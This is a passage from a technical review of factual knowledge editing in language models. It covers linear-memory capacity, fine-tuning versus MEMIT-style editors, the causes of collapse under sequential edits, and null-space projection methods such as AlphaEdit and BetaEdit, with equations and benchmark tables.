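The other limit is much higher, because it requires only that the right answer score above the wrong ones. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a d-by-d matrix W that has to link p random keys to p different random outputs. Recall succeeds if, for every key k, the correct output vector u has a larger score uᵀWk than all the others. For large d, they found that the most associations any matrix can store is given by

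p log p = d²/2

They derived this for a simplified version in which each key has its own set of competing outputs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proved the same threshold for the original problem.

An informal argument by Barnfield and colleagues explains the logarithm. The correct answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about √p/d. The largest of p such scores is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero. Recall starts to fail when this largest score reaches 1, which gives d² = 2p ln p. For d = 4,096, the formula gives p ≈ 630,000. The logarithm is natural, and using base 10 would wrongly give about 1.4 million.

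Kohonen's plain sum of outer products also does fairly well by this standard. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it succeeds with p associations when d² is more than 8p ln p, which allows up to about 170,000 associations at this size.

For a real layer, 630,000 is only an order of magnitude, for several reasons:

- The formula is exact only as d grows without limit. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of −3p ln ln p to the required d², which would raise the estimate to about 860,000.
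- The down-projection is not square. If the number of weights is what matters, as the informal argument suggests, its 14,336 × 4,096 entries would allow about 2 million associations.
- The theory chooses the whole matrix freely, whereas an editor has to preserve whatever training put there.
- At the limit, correct answers win only narrowly. An edit needs a larger margin to survive a paraphrase that shifts the key.
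- Real keys cluster by subject and meaning, many facts share an answer, and later layers process the value before the model scores any words.

Even with this uncertainty, a batch of 10,000 facts is under 2% of the estimate, so current batch editors are unlikely to be running out of raw capacity. They are limited more by the values they fix in advance and the old outputs they try to preserve.

### Fine-tuning without a memory theory

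Gradient descent can avoid the first of these constraints. The layer can return any value that leads to the right answer, rather than one chosen beforehand, and gradient descent can adjust the values for all the facts together.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method to the training procedure. Earlier researchers trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through the whole set repeatedly, as in ordinary training. With 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this change alone raised the efficacy of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. Training on several facts at a time also reduced the damage to general ability. *Is Fine-Tuning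 an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that on facts stated in free text, fine-tuning's advantage over other editing methods grew as the batch size rose from 1 to 100.

Yang and colleagues then tried 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama-3-8B to find the best place to train. Almost all of them, including those that trained attention, gave near-perfect efficacy. Generalisation and general ability varied more, and for Llama-3 they chose the down-projection at layer 22, well above the layers that MEMIT edits. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, wrote 100,000 zsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B, a rare test on a model much larger than 8 billion parameters. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalisation 57.6%, and the average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

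In Yang and colleagues' comparison, after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, efficacy was 99.0% for LocFT-BF, 64.5% for AlphaEdit and 26.2% for MEMIT. These results overstate the advantage of LocFT-BF's gradient descent, because it trained on all the facts together, while the comparison was set up for successive edits, which MEMIT handles badly. When Liu and colleagues applied the joint least-squares solution for 6,000 zsRE facts to the same model, efficacy was 97.7% and generalisation was 94.7%. Their scoring was more lenient than Yang and colleagues', which had the model write freely, but most of the apparent gap probably comes from comparing joint with successive editing.

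Fine-tuning has been used to write many more facts at once. Jeong and colleagues trained a single down-projection in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on up to 150,000 zsRE facts, using either LocFT-BF or KLOD, their objective that limits changes to the model's other predictions. They call the edits sequential, but they train on the whole set jointly. At 150,000 facts, efficacy was still around 90% with both objectives, though this was measured under teacher forcing, where the unedited model already scores 26%. The table shows specificity, which here is the share of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts that editing left unchanged.

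| Method | 3,000 edits | 150,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 86.5 | about 60 |
| LocFT-BF | 51.2 | about 30 |
| UltraEdit | 35.2 | about 10 |

The 150,000 facts are more than ten times the number of values that the matrix could return exactly, and about a quarter of the idealised capacity for a square matrix. One matrix can therefore plausibly hold them, but only because the right answer just has to score higher than the alternatives, which doesn't require the matrix to return an exact value.

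UltraEdit lies between MEMIT and fine-tuning. As Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, describe it, the method records the state entering a layer where the model predicts the answer, and the gradient that would make that answer more likely. It then solves

Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + I)⁻¹

where the columns of H are the states and those of V are rescaled gradients. This is MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix in place of the old keys. It needs no subject token, no search for a value and no sample of Wikipedia. Gu and colleagues argue that continually normalising the states and gradients does the work of the missing covariance. However, the H in the formula is not normalised, so the normalisation affects only the size and direction of V.

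Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit maintains high accuracy after 2 million edits. Other groups' results are much less favourable. Yang and colleagues measured 34.9% efficacy after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found that general ability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. Jeong and colleagues measured 63.5% efficacy after 3,000 edits under teacher forcing.

### What batch success supports

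Fine-tuning can write at least as many facts as MEMIT, so the number of facts an editor can write doesn't support Meng and colleagues' account of storage. It isn't evidence against linear memory either, because when LocFT-BF trains only a down-projection, the result is still a matrix that returns a value for each key. Fine-tuning doesn't rely on the rest of the account, including the special role of the subject's last token and of the middle layers.

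The memory theory may still help with specificity. On CounterFact, Llama-3 lost nearly all of its original answers to unrelated prompts after LocFT-BF edits, while the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit stayed within a point of the side memories. The tests differ, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but an editor that takes existing keys into account would be expected to have one. KLOD recovers part of this advantage without using information about keys.

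MEMIT's results support the claim that, in models of up to 20 billion parameters, a linear approximation is accurate enough to predict where new facts can be written. This works because the keys of thousands of subjects are distinct enough and later layers tolerate enough error in the values. The results don't show that training stored the old facts in the same way, because MEMIT's formula, like the rank-one formula, would work just as well on a matrix that stored no facts.

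## Why models break when edits are made one after another

Corrections usually arrive over time, so an editing method often has to change a model that it has already edited. A model that still works after 10,000 edits computed together in one batch may stop producing sensible text after a few hundred edits applied one by one.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 successive rank-one edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing the models along the way. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, and the models slowly lost facts edited earlier, even though no subject was edited twice. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, broke the model. It lost almost all the edited facts, could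 no longer be edited successfully, and failed at simple language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. When MEMIT was used to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model lasted for about 1,400 edits and lost roughly a third as many facts.

With constrained fine-tuning, the model's performance on the language tasks declined gradually, without a sudden collapse, but the model retained only a few earlier edits at any time.

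The researchers also applied each edit that had triggered collapse to an unedited model. The rank-one edits still made the model collapse, and they moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit, so the problem lay in those particular edits. The MEMIT edits did not make the unedited model collapse, so MEMIT's collapse must depend on earlier edits.

### An error in the code

The fault turned out to be in the software. Meng and colleagues' derivation uses one key throughout, the average k̄ over several random prefixes. Their published code mixed it with kᵘ, the key from the prompt without a prefix:

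Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wkᵘ)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ)

The denominator is always positive when the update uses a single key, because it is then a squared length after whitening. If the update uses two different keys, the denominator is a dot product, which can come close to zero and make the change to the weights enormous.

Two groups found this independently. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 for the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for normal edits. The numerators differed only by a factor of two. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that ruined the model had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token has unusual keys in these models, so kᵘ was very different from k̄, which came from later positions. Llama-3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers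 insert a marker before the text, and they collapse too without it. Llama-2's tokenizer also inserts a marker, but 21 CounterFact edits whose subjects end in a full stop still break the model, for unknown reasons.

Using k̄ throughout prevented the collapse. The worst perplexity after one of these edits to GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. However, most of the edits failed, with an efficacy of only 5.2%, because the test prompts still produced the unusual key kᵘ. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100%. A memory would behave this way if it stored a value under one key and then received a very different one.

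In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested the correction on 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Keys in the formula | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Averaged key throughout | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| Key without a prefix throughout | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

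Either consistent choice prevented the sudden collapse, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused it. With the original code, a sequence of edits could fail at the first subject that triggered this collapse, regardless of how much the keys overlapped, so such failures are not evidence about how models store facts.

The correction did not stop gradual damage. With the averaged key, the score on neighbouring subjects was 80.6% when each edit started from the original weights, but 59.5% after 5,000 sequential edits. Gupta and colleagues also found that the updates kept growing and that performance on other tasks still declined.

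### Weights that grow

Researchers have repeatedly found that the edited matrix's norm grows over long sequences of edits. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-2 XL on zsRE and summed the absolute values of the matrix's entries. The sum rose by 317% under rank-one editing and 61% under MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked.

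*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way that growth in the edited weights can harm a model, rather than merely accompany its failure. Over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that existing keys rarely use. The proposed mechanism is that larger weights produce larger outputs, so the edited layers increasingly outweigh the rest of the network. This helps the model produce the new answers but masks information that other tasks need.

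They also tested one source of the growth, the search for the target value, which continues long after the new answer has become the model's most probable one. Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts learned before editing, but 75% to 99% to edited facts, depending on the editor. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer ranked first raised efficacy after 10,000 edits from 72.7% to 88.4% for AlphaEdit and from 49.7% to 65.8% for MEMIT. With an added penalty on the size of the matrix, they made 10,000 edits without a loss on their six general tests.

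Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth speeds up. If C is the identity matrix, a rank-one edit with key kₙ and target value vₙ changes the norm of W by an exact amount:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖vₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁kₙ‖²) / ‖kₙ‖²

The matrix grows only when the new value is longer than the value it replaces. In experiments, the search returned longer values as the matrix grew, which enlarged it further. If the average increase in ‖W‖² is proportional to ‖W‖², growth is exponential. For example, if ‖W‖² increased by 0.2% per edit, the norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 7.4 times after 2,000. Under MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm did rise roughly in a straight line in both Llama-3 and GPT-J.

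To break the loop, they rescaled each new value, without changing its direction, to a typical length measured with trial edits on the original model. They then applied edits one at a time, in sequences of up to 20,877 facts for CounterFact and 19,086 for zsRE. The table shows percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
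| None | 7.2 | 89.8 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| With rescaled values | 98.0 | 60.4 | 93.2 |

MEMIT's scores near 50% on CounterFact are what a collapsed model gets by chance, because the test only measures which of two objects is more probable. Rescaling the values prevented the collapse. Because rescaling changes only their length, this is good evidence that overlong values contribute to collapse. The severity depends on the model, though. AlphaEdit still scored 97.3% on zsRE in Qwen2.5-7B without rescaling.

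The experiment leaves open whether overlapping keys also contribute to the collapse. The side effect of an edit on another fact is the whitened overlap p times the residual, so at the same overlap, longer values usually cause larger side effects. This fills a gap in Hu and colleagues' account of overcrowding, because typical overlaps looked too small to ruin a model within a few hundred edits but could do so if residuals grow exponentially. With rescaled values, the model did not collapse, but specificity fell by 29 points, so edits were still affecting other facts.

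### Dominant directions

Another approach is to find where in the matrix W the damage occurs. Singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ, each of which turns input along v into output along u, scaled by σ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, argue that a model's general abilities depend on the pieces with the largest σ and that repeated edits corrupt them.

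Llama-3-8B retained about 62.6% of its original score on four language tasks when its MLP matrices were rebuilt from only the components with the largest singular values, keeping 5% of the sum of the singular values. At least three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses would also keep a large share of its score.

Their perturbation test is more convincing. They divided the pieces into ten groups with equal shares of the total strength, then added random noise of the same overall size to one group at a time. Noise in the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest three had little effect. This shows that damaging the strongest pieces is enough to harm a model, but not that edits cause collapse in this way.

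The timing makes it uncertain whether changes in the dominant directions cause the model to break. During 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds, editing success and general ability deteriorated rapidly after round 10, but the similarity between the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual dominant directions rotated more gradually and were nearly at right angles to their original positions by round 20. Weight growth could also produce this rotation, because once the accumulated edits are larger than the original matrix, they determine which directions dominate.

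Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by deleting the part of every update that involved a dominant input or output direction. With this filter, MEMIT reached 83.5% efficacy on zsRE in Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, in a setting where it otherwise degraded rapidly. But the filter also makes each update smaller, so it may help by limiting growth in the weights. Deleting an equally large part of each update in other directions would separate the two effects.

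*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports that failures also coincide with swings in a measure of how evenly neurons' weight vectors spread across directions.

### Weak directions

Ren and colleagues instead locate the weakness in directions along which a layer's hidden states barely vary. They divide the change that an edit causes along each direction by the typical size of the original signal there, so the same absolute change gives a much larger ratio where the signal is weak. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction is about 100 million times as strong as the weakest, so some ratios will be very large.

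A large ratio does not necessarily mean a large effect on the model. If a signal typically has size 0.00001, a change of 0.001 is 100 times that size but may still be too small to affect later layers. The perturbation test by Zhang and colleagues also gives some reason for doubt, since noise in the weakest directions of the weights did little harm. However, the weak directions of a weight matrix are not the same as the weak directions of hidden states.

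The evidence connecting the ratios to failure is correlational. For rank-one editing, larger ratios went with lower scores on all four tests that Ren and colleagues used, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. For MEMIT, the correlation was −0.96 for edit success but not significant for paraphrases, and for AlphaEdit none of the four correlations was significant. The p-values imply only nine measurements per method, and a strong rank correlation is easy to get when damage and ratios both increase steadily over a sequence of edits. The researchers describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

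### Updates that forget earlier edits

These accounts describe what happens to the weights or activations. Liu and colleagues, whose study of sequential editing supplied the batch-equivalent results for Qwen3-8B, instead ask whether the usual procedure solves the right problem. Applying MEMIT's formula repeatedly does not give the joint least-squares solution, because each update protects the sampled old keys but not the keys of facts edited earlier.

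An update that gives the joint solution needs one extra matrix. Let

Aₜ = K₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ

where K₀K₀ᵀ includes the chosen weight on the old keys. Let Δₜ be the total change after t edits and rᵢ = vᵢ − W₀kᵢ the residual of edit i, measured from the original weights W₀. The joint solution satisfies

ΔₜAₜ = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ

All the terms on the right except the last add up to Δₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁, and Aₜ₋₁ equals Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ. Substituting gives

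ΔₜAₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of Aₜ and adding W₀ to both sides then yields the update:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

In exact arithmetic, this produces the same matrix as solving for all t edits at once. The editor doesn't have to keep a list of old edits, because Aₜ stays the same size however many keys it accumulates.

A small example shows the difference. K₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix, W₀ = 0, and the two facts to be written have keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each with a target value of 1. The first edit produces the row (0.5, 0) under either rule. This row returns 0.3 for k₂, leaving a residual of 0.7.

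Without history, the second edit adds 0.7k₂/2 = (0.21, 0.28). The result is (0.71, 0.28), with a norm of 0.763. With history,

A₂ = [2.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64] and k₂ᵀA₂⁻¹ = (0.165, 0.440)

so the second edit adds 0.7 times that row, or (0.115, 0.308). The result is (0.615, 0.308), with a norm of 0.688, exactly as in the joint solution. The second write now leans away from the first key.

The history-free matrix comes closer to both targets, returning 0.71 and 0.65, whereas the joint solution returns 0.615 for each. But the history-free matrix disturbs the old memory more, and its total squared error on old and new facts is higher, at 0.789 compared with 0.769. The difference is small after two edits but can build up over thousands.

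### How fast the weights can grow

Some sequential editors, including AlphaEdit, already add earlier keys to the penalty. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, these editors still differ from the exact update because they use the residual rₜ from the original weights, without subtracting what earlier edits contributed. In the example, they use a residual of 1 instead of 0.7, which gives a norm of 0.797.

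The researchers derive an upper limit on the norm of Wₜ for each rule:

| Rule | Upper limit on the norm after t edits |
|---|---|
| No history | ‖W₀‖ + Cᵣt / (2√λ) |
| History in the penalty | ‖W₀‖ + (CᵣCₖ/α)(1 + log t) |
| Exact update | ‖W₀‖ + CᵣCₖ/α |

Here Cᵣ and Cₖ are the greatest lengths of the residuals and keys, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α measures how well the keys cover every direction.

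For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, K₀K₀ᵀ = 1, every key is 1, and every edit has the same residual r. Without history, each edit adds r/2, so the total change grows linearly with the number of edits. With history in the penalty, edit t adds r/(t + 1), so the total grows logarithmically. The exact solution after t edits is rt/(t + 1), which never exceeds r.

The weight in this example grows linearly only because the residual stays at r even after earlier edits have written most of the value. If the editor aimed at a fixed value and measured the residual from the current weights, each edit would halve the remaining error and the weight would level off. The history-free limit therefore matters most when target values keep moving away, as they did in the *Norm Anchors* experiments. A linear limit also doesn't explain explosive growth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Cᵣ and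 Cₖ can themselves grow with the weights near collapse.

Adding old keys helps partly because it protects the particular directions that earlier edits used, not just because it strengthens the penalty. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) tested this over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B by replacing the real earlier keys with keys from randomly chosen other edits and, separately, by doubling the usual penalty. Both changes slowed weight growth somewhat, but edits were less successful than with the real keys. This result supports a role for overlap between edits.

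### Ten thousand single edits

Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits one at a time. On CounterFact, standard sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed by about 2,000 edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where edit success and sentiment classification performance dropped sharply. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. After 6,000 edits to the same model, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT scored 96.4% on edit prompts and 69.7% on paraphrases.

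The batch-equivalent version's scores declined only slowly in Qwen3-8B. After 10,000 edits, 91.3% of CounterFact edits still succeeded, but they worked on only about half of the paraphrased prompts, so a stable model can still hold edits that generalise poorly. The norm of the lowest edited matrix rose about 25%, from 170 to 212, while the norms of the other four rose 4% to 12%. The theory puts an upper limit on this growth, but the norms had not stopped rising.

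The 91.3% success rate also depends on how the update is computed. The researchers obtained it by keeping running sums and recalculating the weights from the original matrix. When they updated the weights and the inverse matrix recursively in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors accumulated and success fell to 81.2%.

The proof of equivalence requires fixed keys and residuals, so the editor has to keep the original weights and compute both from them. It also requires either a single edited layer or several layers edited independently. In the usual multi-layer scheme, changing a lower layer alters the keys above it. With target values fixed in advance, that scheme had a success rate of 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for the batch solution. Computing each target on the already edited model raised the scheme's rate to 93.8%, even though this breaks the conditions of the proof. Fixed targets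 are therefore not essential for stability if the editor keeps track of earlier keys.

Repairing each update after computing it helps much less. Liu and colleagues tried four such methods on AlphaEdit without history, including the one based on how evenly weight vectors spread out. The methods delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits.

### Collapse and linear storage

The joint solution writes the same facts into the same MLP matrices without causing collapse, so the rapid collapse under sequential editing does not show that these matrices cannot work as linear memories. Standard sequential editing also departs from the linear theory. In Meng and colleagues' derivation, C covers all the keys already in the memory, so each new key should be added to C after its edit, but the standard procedure leaves it out.

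Collapse also doesn't show that the memory is full. Overlapping keys alone can't explain the rapid failure, because the joint solution involves the same overlap. Hu and colleagues proposed overlap as the fundamental reason, but it probably causes damage in combination with outdated key statistics and growing values. Weight growth is better supported as a cause than changes in dominant or weak directions, because limiting the length of the values delays collapse, although this also reduces interference.

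The success of the exact update strengthens the claim that an editor can use the down-projection as a linear memory for thousands of new facts. Like the success of batch editing, it isn't evidence for the broader claim that training stored facts linearly.

Overlap could still plausibly explain the slow losses that continue after these repairs, such as the decline on neighbouring subjects and the 8.7% of edits that fail in Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits. The exact update makes this easier to test because it removes one source of instability. If overlap is responsible, the failed edits should mostly be those whose keys are closest to the keys of other edits with different values.

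## Whether projecting edits away from existing keys protects old facts

If overlapping keys cause the slow losses that remain, an editor could try to remove the overlap altogether. Null-space projection restricts each edit to directions that existing keys do not use, so the values stored under those keys should stay the same. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues brought this idea from continual learning to model editing, and several later editors build on it.

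### How the projection works

The editor first collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀ and computes K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in key space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction. The editor discards the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and places the others side by side as the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is then

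P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P removes the parts of it that lie along the discarded directions. The guarantee takes one line. If PK₀ = 0, then for any matrix Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

Since old values no longer need a penalty of their own, the editor only has to solve

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term limits the size of the update, and the third protects earlier edits. With R for the residuals, the solution is

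ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the earlier two-dimensional memory, suppose the editor wants to raise the output for k₁ = (1, 0) by 2 and preserve the output for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The edit has to be a multiple of (0.8, −0.6), the only direction at right angles to k₂. Adding the row (2, −1.5) meets both requirements, and the covariance correction produced the same row. But if the editor must also preserve the output for k₃ = (0, 1), no direction is at right angles to both old keys, so P is zero and the editor can't change anything.

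The Space Needle's location is itself an existing fact, so editing it causes a similar conflict. If K₀ included the Space Needle's key, or keys whose linear combination equals it, an exact projection would prevent the edit. The method therefore works only if the edited key lies at least partly outside the protected directions.

An exact projection would be the sharpest practical test of the linear-memory account. An ordinary rank-one edit only minimises the total disturbance, so the occasional loss of an old fact is consistent with the account. With an exact projection, every fact stored under the keys in K₀ should survive any number of edits of any size. If some facts were lost, either the relevant keys were missing from the sample or the facts depend on something other than these key-value pairs.

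### The results and their reproduction

Fang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B with 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edit prompts, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on neighbouring subjects, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model performed as well as before on six general language tests. AlphaEdit also roughly preserved the distribution of the model's internal representations of 1,000 factual prompts, while other editors shifted it.

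In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiments with the published code and added five newer models. The table gives their CounterFact results after 2,000 edits, as percentages.

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Paraphrases after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
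| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The original results replicated, including the loss of about 20 points of specificity in Llama-3-8B. A method that left old facts untouched would not lose so much.

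The Phi-3 result is probably uninformative. Before any editing, the model preferred the false object almost half the time and scored about 2% on zsRE, so the test was probably not measuring its predictions properly. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan blame a normalisation step that rescales the MLP layer's output before it joins the running state. This could stop a new value from having its intended effect, but it couldn't break the guarantee, because if W returns the same vector for an old key, normalising that vector gives the same result as before.

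Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. General performance held steady through 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but several of Llama-3-8B's scores declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000, while GPT-J was much more robust. Llama-3-8B's F1 score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

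Their CounterFact scores at 5,000 edits are harder to believe. Efficacy was 48% to 49% in all four models tested, which is what a collapsed model gets by chance, but by 10,000 edits it was back up to 69% in Llama-3-8B and 98% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J really recovered. An error at the 5,000-edit point seems more likely, since GPT-J's general scores show no collapse there and *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports 97.1% efficacy in GPT-2 XL after 5,000 edits in ten batches of 500. The decline in Llama-3-8B by 10,000 edits is better established, because *EvoEdit* reports a similar efficacy of 66.8% for AlphaEdit at that point.

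The edited models often generated incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, when their scores were high. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the text-generation code. Replacing that code brought the unedited models close to the published values but did not fix the edited ones, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. CounterFact's scores depend only on the probabilities of two objects, so they could stay high despite this kind of damage.

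### Why edits applied singly fail sooner

AlphaEdit fails after far fewer edits when they arrive one at a time. In *LOKI*, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) applied zsRE edits this way to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and AlphaEdit's specificity fell from 94% after 100 edits to 65% after 1,000. In a second test, each edit replaced an invented sentence with a correct one. The model's perplexity on the corrected sentences rose from 5 after 100 edits to about 9,000 after 600, by which point its specificity had fallen to 5%.

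The formula does not explain this. If the editor measures each residual from the current weights, the penalties on ‖ΔP‖² and ‖ΔPKₚ‖² make each step an exact recursive update of the kind described earlier. With fixed keys and values and a single edited layer, making 2,000 edits one at a time would then produce the same matrix as making them in 20 batches of 100.

In practice, the keys and values change during editing. The editor searches for each new value on the current model, so 2,000 single edits give earlier damage 2,000 rounds in which it can affect the next target, compared with 20 rounds for batches of 100. Single edits therefore give overlong values many more chances to compound. The keys saved in Kₚ also go out of date as the lower layers change.

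If this explanation is right, the number of rounds should matter more than the number of facts. The results are consistent with this, since GPT-2 XL still worked after 5,000 edits in ten rounds, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed within 600 rounds of one edit each. But these tests used different models and datasets, so a direct test would vary only the batch size.

### The null space is empty

In *BetaEdit* (May 2026), Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee's condition does not hold. K₀K₀ᵀ is typically full-rank, so no nonzero direction is at right angles to all the sampled keys, and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit's "null space" is the set of directions with eigenvalues below a threshold, which Fang and colleagues give as 0.01 and Liu and colleagues as 0.02.

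PK₀ is therefore not zero, and each edit changes the old outputs slightly. Liu and colleagues call the size of this change knowledge leakage and measure it as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where Δ is the total change so far and V₀ holds the original outputs. Over 2,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which uses no projection.

AlphaEdit was designed to prevent leakage, but it can leak more than MEMIT because it penalizes some changes less. MEMIT penalizes every change in proportion to how much existing keys use that direction. With its usual weight of 15,000, the penalty for a unit change along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 is 150. AlphaEdit allows edits along this direction and applies only its uniform penalty, which Liu and colleagues set to 10.

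The two-dimensional example shows the same effect. With k₂ and k₃ as the old keys, K₀K₀ᵀ has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would count the second direction, which is proportional to (3, −1), as null. Raising the output for k₁ by 2 along this direction means adding the row (2, −0.67), which changes the outputs for k₂ and k₃ by 0.67 and −0.67. The squared errors sum to 0.89, slightly more than the 0.88 left by the covariance correction. The projection can't do better because the covariance correction minimises this sum for the same change in k₁'s output.

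To control the leak, BetaEdit puts the penalty on old keys back into the objective:

minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔPK₀‖²

It also adds the keys of all earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. The next table shows the efficacy, generalisation and specificity of single CounterFact edits, counting only top predictions. All three editors take earlier edits into account.

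| Model | Editor | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT | 87.1 / 65.4 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | BetaEdit | 89.0 / 62.4 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 57.4 / 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MEMIT | 85.3 / 58.3 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | BetaEdit | 90.3 / 60.1 / 8.0 | 78.5 / 54.8 / 3.8 |
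| GPT-J | MEMIT | 74.5 / 40.4 / 7.6 | 27.2 / 15.5 / 2.3 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 95.9 / 50.9 / 6.9 | 82.6 / 40.3 / 3.9 |
| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 96.6 / 52.8 / 6.8 | 86.0 / 41.8 / 4.1 |

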